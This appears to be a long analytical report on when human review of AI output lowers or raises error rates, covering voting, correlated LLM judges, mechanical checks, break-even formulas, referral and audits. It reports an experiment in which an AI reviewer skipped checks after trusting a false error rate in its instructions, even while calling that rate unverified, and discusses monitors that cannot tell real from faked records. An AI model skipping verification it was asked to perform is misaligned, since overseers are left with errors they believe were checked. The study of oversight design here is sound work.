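The studies of correlation between models can't show which is more likely, because people may find different things hard than models do. Shi and colleagues compared people with two models of similar accuracy and did not follow successive generations, so their results don't show it either. The clerk's skill doesn't change in either example, but the catch rate can, so a firm that measured it on last year's model would need to measure it again on this year's.

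## Whether machine checks can replace the human check

The invoice firm could check its model's work without the clerk by asking the model the same question several times, adding a second model, or comparing the ledger with a bank statement. Anyone who thinks that none of these can replace the clerk has to explain why errors in every part of the system would mean that it needs a person.

### How errors compound

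A small error rate per step becomes a large error rate over a long task. If each of a task's *n* steps is right with probability *p*, given that the earlier steps were right, the chance of getting all of them right is *p*ⁿ.

| Error rate per step | 100 steps all right | 10,000 steps all right | 1,000,000 steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | almost never | almost never |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 37% | almost never |
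| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |

Human errors compound in the same way. At the pooled rate for single entry, 0.29% per field, a typist would get 1,000 fields in a row right only about one time in 18. Companies still produce accurate payrolls because they find and correct mistakes along the way. The formula *p*ⁿ assumes that no mistakes are corrected.

### Voting among unreliable parts

The simplest way to correct errors is to take a vote. Suppose three judges answer a yes-or-no question and each errs with probability *e*, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err, which has probability 3*e*²(1 − *e*), or if all three do, which has probability *e*³. The total is

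3*e*² − 2*e*³

With an *e* of 5%, the majority of three such judges errs about 0.7% of the time, and the majority of five errs about 0.12%. Voting helps only if each judge is right more often than not. Otherwise it makes the result worse.

The idea dates from the era of vacuum-tube computers, whose parts failed often. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures that appeared in print in 1956, allowed for the possibility that the part that counts the votes also fails. If it fails with probability *c*, the error rate after the vote is

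*c* + (1 − 2*c*)(3*e*² − 2*e*³)

If *c* is at least 1/6, errors build up from stage to stage until the output is no better than a coin toss. If *c* is below 1/6, the error rate can settle at a stable level. When *c* is 1%, that level is about 1.03%, however many stages the signal passes through. The error rate of a long chain can therefore stay steady even though every part is faulty, including the parts that correct errors.

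This is the most favourable case. Von Neumann's rigorous construction for arbitrary circuits needed parts that fail less than 0.73% of the time. It also roughly tripled the number of parts for each extra stage, which he considered impractical. He assumed that parts fail independently, but admitted that dependent failures would be more realistic.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to language models. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models had usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

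Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, it wins a race to a lead of *k* votes with probability

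1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

If *p* is 99.9% and the winning answer needs a lead of three votes, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves, so a run of a million moves should be entirely correct 99.9% of the time. The lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The system also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these suggested that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Answers of more than about 700 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. The system completed the puzzle without an error, though one move took 18 rounds of voting.

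Nobody had to approve any of the moves, but people did a lot beforehand, and the task was unusually well suited to machine checks. Meyerson and colleagues supplied a correct strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Every move was the same kind of small problem, which could be solved from the current position alone. A program could count the votes because two answers either matched exactly or didn't. The researchers also knew the right move at every step, so they could measure the model's error rate on a sample and use it to choose the vote lead required to accept an answer. They acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle, and they leave tasks that need open-ended planning to future work.

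The model's errors were also close to random. When it attempted the same 10,000 moves twice, it got no move wrong both times. When reading invoices, however, a model can make the same error repeatedly. Suppose it enters the pre-tax total for a certain supplier 90% of the time and the correct total 10% of the time. Voting removes occasional errors by picking the model's most common answer, but here that answer is wrong, so a system that requires a three-vote lead would settle on the wrong total 99.9% of the time.

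### Panels of AI reviewers

A panel of different models might avoid this, if the others don't share the fault. They often do, as the previous section showed, and recent studies have measured how much this costs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts the average correlation *φ* between judges' errors into a number of effective votes:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. With an average *φ* of 0.39, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors.

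In *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026) accept an automatic decision about a research paper only if ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all make it. Requiring unanimity is stricter than a majority vote, but Kohli's nine models were wrong on 9.1% of the items on which they all agreed, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

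The "right" answer in Kohli's test was the one most of 100 people chose, and people disagreed on many of the items, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. The same caution applies to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which examined the 12 errors that a specialised scoring model had made most confidently in each of several datasets. On all but one dataset, three language models between them repeated 30 to 36 of the 36 possible wrong verdicts, compared with a baseline prediction of about 14 to 20. One possible explanation is that the written criterion supported those verdicts and the human labels departed from it.

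Newer models are more accurate but still tend to err together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, and their majority vote was right 93.3%. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a second set of questions, about safety, the three averaged 71% and their majority vote scored 68%.

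How panels of models compare with people depends on the job. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) compared the majority vote of three models with a single trained reviewer in two policy areas at Pinterest. On the F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are right, the models scored 1.8 points lower than the reviewer in one area and 0.6 lower in the other. The majority vote of three people scored 3.4 and 2.7 points higher than the single reviewer. The models cost about 95% less per label than people. Pinterest now uses models to estimate every day how much prohibited content its users see, and sends a random sample of the items to people. It doesn't use these labels to remove content.

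A panel can also catch most errors but wrongly flag a lot of correct work. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested a panel of models on 500 translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, that one of its authors had also labelled. The panel caught 97.4% of the errors, but only 64.5% of the translations it flagged contained one. If it replaced the human expert, about a third of the good translations would be rejected. The expert could instead check only the 287 flagged translations. That would miss about five of the 190 errors, and most of the missed ones would probably be minor.

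Kohli estimates that people make better panels, with ten of them worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. But the estimate comes from a simulation that draws new people at random for every item, while an office has the same few clerks every day, often with the same training. Adding reviewers seems to work better when they list faults than when they vote, because one reviewer can add a fault that the others missed without outvoting them. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested whether AI reviews of scientific papers detected contradictions. Adding a second review usually produced the largest improvement, and accuracy was still rising at six reviews.

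### Checks that need no judgement

Some of the oldest checks in accounting avoid shared misjudgements because they involve no judgement. A check digit, for example, is an extra digit calculated from the others. Suppose a bank adds one to the account number 5382. It chooses the digit so that 5 times the first digit, plus 4 times the second, 3 times the third, 2 times the fourth and the check digit itself, is a multiple of 11. The first four terms add up to 65, so the check digit is 1 and the full number is 53821. If the model misreads the 3 as an 8, the sum is 86, which is not a multiple of 11, and the program rejects the number. This method catches any error in one digit and any swap of two different neighbouring digits. It can't catch a valid account number that belongs to the wrong supplier.

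The trial balance relies on bookkeepers recording every transaction twice, as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another. If the firm buys paper for €540 and someone enters a debit of €540 but a credit of €450, total debits will exceed total credits by €90. But if the model reads the pre-tax total of €1,000 on an invoice for €1,200 and enters €1,000 on both sides, the books still balance. Modern accounting software often copies one typed amount to both sides, so the trial balance can't reveal an error in typing that amount.

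Bank reconciliation compares the ledger with the bank's own record of payments. It would catch a payment of €540 that the ledger shows as €450, even if both sides of the ledger agree. It would miss the pre-tax error if the firm paid the €1,000, but the supplier's monthly statement would then show €200 outstanding. Each of these checks misses errors that another catches, mostly because they use different records.

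A proof assistant such as Lean uses a small core program to check mathematical proofs, and accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The proof can therefore come from a very unreliable source. If a model finds a valid proof in one independent attempt out of ten, 50 attempts will produce at least one 99.5% of the time, and the checker will reject the invalid ones.

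The remaining danger is that people have asked for the wrong thing. For example, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies "return a list in ascending order". Li and colleagues identify this gap between specification and intention as the main risk for tasks that a machine can verify. Once people have reviewed the specification and the checker, the need for human checks during the run can fall to almost nothing.

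Mechanical checks can also limit the damage that a fallible reviewer does. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, had two small models review proposals for tasks with a strict limit to respect and a cost to minimise. When the reviewer could overrule freely, each model replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones. Ali then accepted a change only if the reviewer showed that the proposal broke the limit and the replacement didn't, and a program confirmed the figures. The reviewers could no longer make any correct proposal worse, and they still fixed just as many violations. In a second set of tasks, however, the restriction blocked many good changes to proposals that respected the limit but weren't the best available.

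### Who checks the checker

The obvious objection is that any automatic check can fail, so each one must itself be checked, until a person does the final check. Naito raises a version of this objection.

But people make errors too. If every fallible check needs another check after it, the chain can't end with a person either. In practice it can end anywhere, because each check leaves fewer errors for the next. Suppose 1% of the firm's fields are wrong and each check independently catches 80% of the remaining errors without adding new ones. One check leaves 0.2% wrong, two leave 0.04% and three leave 0.008%, or eight fields out of 100,000. The firm should stop when another check would cost more than the errors it would prevent. The result in this example is the same whether the clerk checks first or last.

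Real checks do add errors, and no later check can correct those added by the last one. Von Neumann pointed out that a system with a single final part can't be more reliable than that part. The same limit applies to a person with the final say over every field. If the clerk spoils one correct field in 1,000, the ledger will have an error rate of about 0.1% even if the model becomes perfect. Von Neumann's solution was to carry each signal on a large bundle of lines and act on what nearly all of them showed, so that no single failure could change the result. The firm could similarly have three reviewers look at each proposed change and require two to approve it. If each independently approves a bad change one time in 1,000, at least two will approve it about three times in a million.

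Testing a checker also takes much less work than repeating all its checks. The firm can test a reconciliation program on invoices with planted errors and repeat the test whenever the program changes. People may well have to design those tests, but that is a much smaller role than making the final decision on each output.

### When the record cannot settle the question

Li and colleagues have a better objection, which would apply even to monitors that never misread a record. Suppose two situations leave the same record, but the system did what it should in only one of them. A monitor that reads only the record has to give the same verdict in both, so it will be wrong in one. Adding more monitors doesn't help if they all read the same record.

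Li and colleagues give the example of a reference in a scientific paper. An invented reference can have plausible authors, a title, a journal and a year, and nothing in the paper distinguishes it from a real one. They cite an audit which found that, early in 2026, about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a work that doesn't exist. In another example, a programming agent has to update one service but reaches it through an alias. If the alias points to a different service and every response looks just as it would from the right one, rereading the log won't reveal the mistake.

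The invoice firm has this problem whenever an invoice in a familiar supplier's name lists a new bank account number. The supplier may have changed banks, or a criminal may have copied its invoice. If the genuine and fake invoices would look identical, even a hundred models can't distinguish them.

Neither can the clerk, because Li and colleagues' proof makes no assumption about how the monitor works. As with the smudged digit that could be a 3 or an 8, the answer has to come from outside the record, and people are only one source of it:

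| What the record leaves open | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Does the cited paper exist? | A search of a library database |
| Does the new account belong to the supplier? | A check by the bank that name and number match, or a call to a phone number already on file |
| Did all ten boxes arrive? | A scanner or scale at the warehouse door, or someone who counts them |
| Did the consultant do the work well? | The people who worked with the consultant |
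| Did the director agree to a higher price on the phone? | The director or the supplier |

A person has to supply the information when only a person observed the fact, or when the question is what somebody wants. A database or sensor is enough when someone has recorded the fact, or could record it, in a form that a program can read. Recording more facts can therefore reduce the need for a person. If the firm recorded its calls, a program could find out what the director agreed to. Recording can't remove the need entirely, because someone with the authority to set goals still has to set them.

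Sensors and databases supply only what somebody thought to collect, while a warehouse worker counting boxes may also notice that they are wet. That human advantage is hard to replace, but the worker can report the wet boxes without having the final say over the ledger. Outside records can also be wrong. For example, a criminal who can alter the firm's supplier database can defeat a check against it.

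It is unclear how often the record lacks the answer. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read the logs of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Most of these failures therefore called for closer reading of the existing log. A second program that looked for contradictions might have caught many of them, as might a person with time to read the log.

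### How far apart to check

Li and colleagues also ask how often a long task needs a check. They divide the task into segments and require each segment to have at least a chosen probability *τ* (tau) of being entirely correct before the check at its end. If each step is right with probability *p*, the longest allowable segment is

ln *τ* / ln *p*, rounded down

With a *p* of 0.95 and a *τ* of 0.5, this gives a limit of 13 steps, because 0.95¹³ is about 0.51 and 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.49. With the same *τ*, the limit is 68 steps if *p* is 0.99 and 6,931 if *p* is 0.9999. If *p* stays at 0.95 but *τ* is 0.9, the limit is two steps. The formula always requires checks while *p* is below 1, but it allows them to be arbitrarily rare and doesn't require a person to do them.

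A target of 0.5 allows almost half of the segments to contain an error when they reach the check, so the result depends heavily on how reliable the check is. Li and colleagues' example has 100 steps and eight checkpoints, each of which corrects a faulty segment 99% of the time. The chance that at least one checkpoint leaves an error is then at most 3.8%. But in the experiments Panko reviewed, people checking spreadsheets caught only about 60% of errors on average. With a 60% check, the limit rises to 82%. Checking more often doesn't solve this, since a 60% check after every step gives 87%.

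More frequent checks do limit how much work an error can spoil before the next check. For the same reason, Li and colleagues would add a check before any serious, irreversible action, even when the formula doesn't require one. At the invoice firm, that means checking a new account number before the money leaves the bank.

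## When a human reviewer lowers the error rate

The number of errors a reviewer fixes depends on how many outputs the machine gets wrong, and the number they introduce depends on how many it gets right. One can calculate the machine error rate at which these two numbers are equal.

### The break-even error rate

As before, *e* is the machine error rate and *d* is the catch rate. Let *f* be the false-change rate, the probability that the reviewer replaces a correct output with a wrong one. After review, the share of outputs still wrong is

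*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The left-hand term counts the errors the reviewer misses, and the right-hand term counts the errors the reviewer adds. Review helps only if the total is below *e*, which means that *ed* must exceed (1 − *e*)*f*. Rearranging gives

*e* > *f* / (*d* + *f*)

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. Below it, the reviewer adds more errors than they remove.

Suppose the invoice clerk catches 60% of wrong fields, the average that Panko found for spreadsheets, and introduces errors into 1% of correct ones. The break-even rate, above which the clerk reduces the number of errors, is 0.01/0.61, or about 1.6%. If the model gets 5% of the firm's 100,000 monthly fields wrong, the clerk cuts the wrong fields from 5,000 to 2,950. If the model gets 1% wrong, the clerk misses 400 errors and adds 990, so the wrong fields increase from 1,000 to 1,390. If it gets 0.1% wrong,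 they increase from 100 to about 1,040.

The clerk in the first invoice example was more careful, fixing 700 fields and spoiling only 100, which gives a break-even rate of about 0.14%. Most of the difference between the two clerks' rates comes from the false changes. If the careless clerk caught every error but spoiled 1% of correct fields, the break-even rate would fall only from 1.6% to 1.0%.

The firm can reduce false changes by altering the procedure. Instead of typing over a doubtful field, the clerk flags it, and someone settles each flag against the scan or by phoning the supplier. If the catch rate stays at 60% but *f* falls to 0.05%, the break-even rate falls to about 0.08%:

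| Machine error rate | Wrong fields before review | After the clerk overwrites fields | After the clerk flags fields and someone settles each flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 2,950 | about 2,050 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,390 | about 450 |
| 0.1% | 100 | about 1,040 | about 90 |
| 0.01% | 10 | about 1,000 | about 54 |

The clerk notices just as many errors under both procedures. The improvement comes from removing the clerk's final authority, which weakens the argument that people should have it. A person may still resolve the flags, but only for a few fields and with the evidence available.

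Somebody has to resolve the problems that are flagged. In 31% of the failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something flagged a problem, but no response removed the error.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) shows how much a reviewer's authority can matter, although its reviewers were AI models. In the study, one model answered questions and revised its answers after a review. When the model reviewed itself, it caught more errors than any other reviewer but also rejected 35% of its correct answers. After 15 of these 18 false rejections, the model gave the same correct answer again, and after the other three it gave a wrong one. If it had changed its answer after every false rejection, it would have done worse than with no review. A reviewer from a different model family caught fewer errors but was the only one that significantly improved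 accuracy.

### How good the reviewer has to be

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same break-even condition in terms of accuracy. If a machine is right 75% of the time, a reviewer must be more than three times as likely to fix a wrong output as to spoil a right one. At 95% accuracy the ratio must exceed 19, and by the same formula it must exceed 999 at 99.9%. Even a reviewer who fixes every error can't lower the error rate of a 95% accurate machine if they spoil more than one in 19 correct outputs.

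In one of Reitich's experiments, two small language models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, answered 500 arithmetic problems, then answered them again after seeing each other's worked solutions. After seeing Llama's solutions, Mistral fixed 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 right ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. After seeing Mistral's solutions, Llama fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers and spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. If Llama fixed and spoiled answers at the same rates, its initial error rate would have had to be above about 41%, rather than the actual 16%, for it to benefit.

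The two rates can change with what the reviewer is given. When Reitich gave a model an extra piece of material while it revised 357 working programs, the number it broke rose from 28 to 100. A firm that redesigns the clerk's screen may therefore need to measure *d* and *f* again.

It also needs to record fixes and new errors separately. In *SIRIS* (2026), AI models reconsidered whether to keep research recommendations that came from a faulty simulator. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and made 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 new errors. A manager who saw only Terra's net gain of two correct choices could easily miss that its review had changed 32.

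A better model can also raise the break-even rate, because the catch rate may be lower for its errors, as in the smudged-invoice example. If the catch rate fell from 60% to 33% while *f* stayed at 1%, the break-even rate would rise from 1.6% to 2.9%.

### When the original argument holds

If the reviewer never makes a correct output wrong (*f* = 0), the break-even rate is also zero, so a reviewer who catches even a few wrong outputs will lower the error rate of any imperfect machine. If the reviewer also costs nothing, there is never a reason to stop the review, and the inference from "machines will always make some errors" to "keep the reviewer permanently" is valid.

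A reviewer that never spoils a right answer is hard to find. Reitich reanalyses an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 mathematics problems correctly. When researchers asked it to correct itself, its score fell to 183, so it must have changed at least eight right answers to wrong ones. When they let it revise only the answers they knew to be wrong, its score rose to 195. The false-change rate was zero in that version because the researchers used an answer key to keep the model from revising its correct answers, but anyone with such a key could use its answers directly.

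Ali's rule that a program must confirm a reviewer's correction before it counts comes closer to a practical solution, but it only works for things a program can check. A firm can't use it to decide whether a consultant's invoice belongs under training or marketing.

### Costs and stakes

Checking takes time, so even a reviewer who never makes mistakes may not be worth having. Michel Baudin's blog (2017) describes a rule for the same problem in manufacturing, proposed in 1986 by the quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming. A factory should inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. Otherwise it should inspect none. If inspecting a part costs €1 and accepting a defective one costs €100, the threshold is 1%.

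Deming's ratio leaves out inspectors' mistakes. *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* modelled production lines with inspectors who err. Under some conditions, the inspectors' error rate significantly changed the best number and placement of inspection points.

For a reviewer who can change outputs, let *L* be the average loss from an error that the reviewer could fix, *K* the average loss from a false change, and *c* the cost of checking one output. Review pays if

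*edL* > (1 − *e*)*fK* + *c*

Suppose the clerk costs €30 an hour and takes five seconds a field, so checking everything costs about €4,200 a month. If each error costs the firm €5 and the model gets 1% of fields wrong, the flagging procedure prevents about €3,000 of losses and causes about €250. It more than halves the number of errors but leaves the firm about €1,450 a month worse off, even if settling the flags takes no time. These costs raise the break-even error rate from 0.08% to about 1.5%.

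When the stakes are high, a review can be worth paying for even if it adds errors. Suppose the model gets only 0.1% of fields wrong, and the firm uses the careless clerk, who raises the number of wrong fields from 100 to about 1,040. At €5 an error, the review costs the firm about €8,900 a month, including the clerk's time. But suppose one of the model's errors would occasionally send €200,000 to a stranger, and the clerk has a 60% chance of catching it. The review then saves an average of €120,000 for each such error, so it is worth paying for if one would otherwise happen about once a year or more.

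This works only if the clerk's own mistakes cost little. If just one of the roughly 1,000 fields the clerk spoils each month sends €200,000 to the wrong account, the review does more harm than good. The firm would do much better if the clerk checked only the bank details on large payments. If there are 500 of these fields a month, the clerk could read them in about 42 minutes and would spoil about five.

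Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes sorting fields into five classes by the harm an error would do, from cosmetic to legally critical. The class depends on how people will use the field. A date may matter only moderately in a search index but be critical if it sets a filing deadline. Lonkar also proves that a good weighted average can hide a bad result on a critical field, because enough correct street names can offset a wrong account number. The paper contains no experiment, but its advice is sensible. A firm should calculate a separate break-even rate for each kind of field.

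### An AI reviewer that weighed the costs

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested whether an AI reviewer would check more when errors were more common. A Claude model reviewed short briefs, each containing nine figures from companies' financial filings. Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of the briefs. The instructions set the time lost at three minutes for each line looked up and ten hours for each error that reached the client.

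Checking all nine lines therefore took 27 minutes, and saved time overall only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the briefs contained an error. Because each faulty brief had one wrong figure, that is one wrong figure in 200. The threshold would change if these times were different.

The reviewer behaved much as this calculation recommends. When it was told that 2% of briefs were faulty, it checked nothing in about three quarters of the briefs. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of briefs, and from 10% upwards it checked every line in all of them. It rarely checked only part of a brief, although partial checks had some value. In a separate test, one lookup caught 32% of the planted errors, three caught 48% and nine caught them all.

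The model's main weakness was that it relied on the error rate in its instructions. Lijo told it that 3% of briefs were faulty when the true figure was 30%. It then looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. When it had the true rate, none did. Based on the time estimates in its instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of damage. Warning the model to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

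The experiment used one AI reviewer and gave it the costs in writing, so it is weak evidence about how people behave. But it shows that a break-even rule can be harmful when it uses the wrong error rate.

Lijo's mathematical model also implies that, until the machine is good enough to use unchecked, improving it saves the reviewer time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate. Suppose it takes a reviewer five minutes on average to find an error if there is one, ten minutes to repair it, and ten hours to deal with it later if it is missed. The best policy is to check each draft for about 18 minutes if 30% of drafts are faulty, and for about six minutes if 3% are. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts still contain an error afterwards. The calculation assumes that the reviewer never spoils a correct draft.

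### Sending only some cases to a person

Selective referral, which sends a person only the cases where the machine is uncertain or the stakes are high, can make a harmful reviewer useful. At a 1% machine error rate, the careless clerk who reviews all 100,000 fields raises the number of wrong fields from 1,000 to 1,390. Suppose the machine instead refers only the 5,000 fields it is least sure about, and these contain 800 of the 1,000 errors. The error rate among them is 16%, about ten times the break-even rate. The clerk fixes 480 fields and spoils 42, which leaves 562 wrong fields in the ledger.

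The gain depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the 5,000 fields would contain about 50 errors. The clerk would fix 30 of them and introduce about 50 new ones, leaving the ledger slightly worse than with no review.

To choose a sensible cut-off, the firm also needs the model's confidence to be calibrated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that a calibrated model minimises expected cost by referring a case when its chance of being right is below

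1 − (cost of referral / cost of an error)

If an error is four times as bad as a referral, the cut-off is 75%. This formula assumes that human reviewers are always correct, as does *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026). Lonkar's version subtracts the chance that an error remains after review. If that chance is 10%, the cut-off falls to 65%, so the model should refer fewer cases.

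Language models' confidence is often a poor guide to their accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals, and the models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 comparisons. Some tended to decide a case themselves when they had little more than an even chance of being right, while others usually referred it to a human even at 90%. After one model was trained to calculate the expected costs, its choices were almost perfect when it was told how accurate its predictions were, and right about 84% of the time when it wasn't.

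The problem also affects a newer model, GPT-6 Luna. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested it on legal questions, some of which had no correct option. In those cases, the model still chose an option 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91%. Making it abstain when its stated confidence was below 90% reduced these mistakes, but finding a suitable cut-off required questions with known answers. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) also uses a separate set of such questions to certify a cut-off, but the certificate is much less reliable when later cases differ from those questions.

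The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers may be a better measure of how sure it is than what it says when asked. In *LoMASA*, Liu and Du (2026) built an assistant that helps salespeople revise price quotes. On average, the probabilities its model assigned to possible answers were within about two percentage points of how often those answers were right. When the same model stated its confidence in words, the gap was more than 12 points.

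In 1,512 simulated decisions, the assistant settled 38.0% itself and referred 19.5% to the salesperson. It sent the other 42.5% to a manager, regardless of the model's confidence, because they broke a fixed rule such as a discount limit. The assistant was right on 89.4% of the decisions it settled, the same as a program that followed only the pricing rules. Fewer of its commitments later proved too unprofitable, 2.6% compared with the program's 4.5%. But it missed 15 of the 49 risky cases that no fixed rule covered. The test ended when a case reached a person, so it didn't measure how well the salesperson or the manager would have decided.

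A referral system can gradually reduce the amount of work people do, but that amount can also rise again. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) relied entirely on people to code workplace injuries before 2014. BLS's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* gives the share of each type of code assigned by a computer program. In 2014, the program assigned 26% of occupation codes and none of the other types. By 2019, it assigned between 71% and 94% of each type. In 2020, its share fell to between 50% and 73%, possibly because the pandemic brought unfamiliar cases.

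The biggest gap in selective referral is that it misses errors the model makes with high confidence. A model that misunderstands an invoice and enters the supplier's pre-tax total may assign that number high confidence. Chohlas-Wood's simulation of food-benefit reviews has a similar gap, because AI flags can't reveal a job that the household never mentioned. Checking the flags alone brought 19 of 27 jurisdictions below the error rate at which they would have to pay part of the benefits. Adding ordinary reviews of risky unflagged cases raised the number to 26.

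### Auditing a random sample

A random sample can reveal mistakes that the machine made with high confidence, because items are chosen regardless of confidence. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An auditor who finds none in 3,000 fields can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%, because at any higher rate a sample with no errors would occur less than 5% of the time. When a sample has no errors, this upper limit is about three divided by the sample size. One error among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

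People audited clerical work this way long before AI. Minton, a statistician at the US Census Bureau, published rules for deciding whether a coder, typist or keypunch operator was meeting quality standards. The bureau's staff could meet a standard without being perfect, and a firm can judge a model the same way.

The firm can use a sample to decide whether to end a review. The careless clerk's review has a break-even error rate of 1.6%, so about 180 fields without an error would be enough to justify ending it. The flagging procedure has a break-even rate of 0.08%, so ending it would require about 3,600 error-free fields. Stopping a good review requires much stronger evidence than stopping a bad one. A model with a true error rate of 0.05% would have only about a one-in-six chance of making no errors in 3,600 fields, so the firm would probably need a bigger sample that allows for a few errors.

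These figures assume that errors are independent and that the auditor catches all of them. Lonkar warns that treating many invoices that share a supplier's template as independent can seriously overstate what a sample proves. Lijo's drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. If the briefs were independent, its error rate would be below 2.1% with 95% confidence, well under the 4.5% threshold. But they came from only 20 sets of filings, so the evidence is weaker than that. Missed errors also weaken the evidence. If the auditor catches only 60% of errors, a clean sample of 3,000 puts the rate below about 0.17%, rather than 0.1%.

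### Oversight of a very accurate machine

As machine errors become rarer, the different kinds of human oversight stop being worthwhile at different points:

| Kind of oversight | When it stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Reviewing every output, with power to overwrite it | The machine error rate falls below the reviewer's break-even rate, adjusted for costs |
| Flagging doubtful outputs for someone to settle | The same, but usually at a much lower error rate |
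| Reviewing uncertain cases | The error rate among the referred cases falls below break-even |
| Approving high-stakes actions | The expected harm prevented is less than the cost of checking and of wrongly blocking good actions |
| Auditing random samples | The chance and cost of an undetected change no longer justify the audit |

As a machine becomes more accurate, full review by a human with final authority is usually the first form of oversight to stop reducing errors. Referring doubtful cases to a human might still help even when the machine is very accurate. Suppose the model gets 100 of 100,000 fields wrong but can flag 1,000 doubtful ones that contain 60 of the errors. The careless clerk would fix 36 errors and introduce about nine by reviewing only the flagged fields, whereas reviewing every field would add hundreds of errors.

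Sample audits can stay useful for even longer. Auditors don't change individual outputs, so they can't introduce errors into correct ones, although a false alarm might lead the firm to withdraw a good model. The sample also doesn't need to grow with the amount of work. To rule out an error rate of 0.1%, a firm needs a sample of about 3,000 fields with no errors, whether it processes 100,000 fields or ten million.

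An audit needs a larger sample when the tolerable error rate is lower. For very rare disasters, it is more practical to limit what the machine can do and provide ways to reverse its actions than to wait for an audit to find one.

An audit can be worth keeping even when the current error rate is close to zero, because the rate may change. At the clerk's speed and pay, checking 3,000 fields a month costs about €125. Suppose a new invoice layout causes 500 errors a month at €5 each, and without the audit nobody would notice for another six months. Catching the fault saves €15,000, so the audit pays for itself if such faults happen more than once every ten years. Whether to keep it depends on how likely the machine is to get worse and whether a cheaper check would catch the problem.

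## What happens when people review machine output

The break-even formula shows how good a reviewer has to be, but it takes experiments to find out whether people are that good. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pools experiments on people working with generative AI (models that produce things like text and images). Its AI agents find new papers, extract the numbers and update the results. The run of 26 October 2026 covered 420 papers.

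The experiments measured different outcomes, such as test scores and completion times, so the review converts each result to a common scale, Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual results vary), with a slight correction for small samples. If people working alone average 70 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a *g* of 0.5 means people working with AI average 75.

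| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, against the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 | 171 |

People working with AI did better than people working alone, but on average the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger. The improvement over people working alone is weak evidence that a reviewer is worth keeping, because a clerk who copied every answer from an excellent model would also greatly outperform a clerk working alone, while adding nothing to the model.

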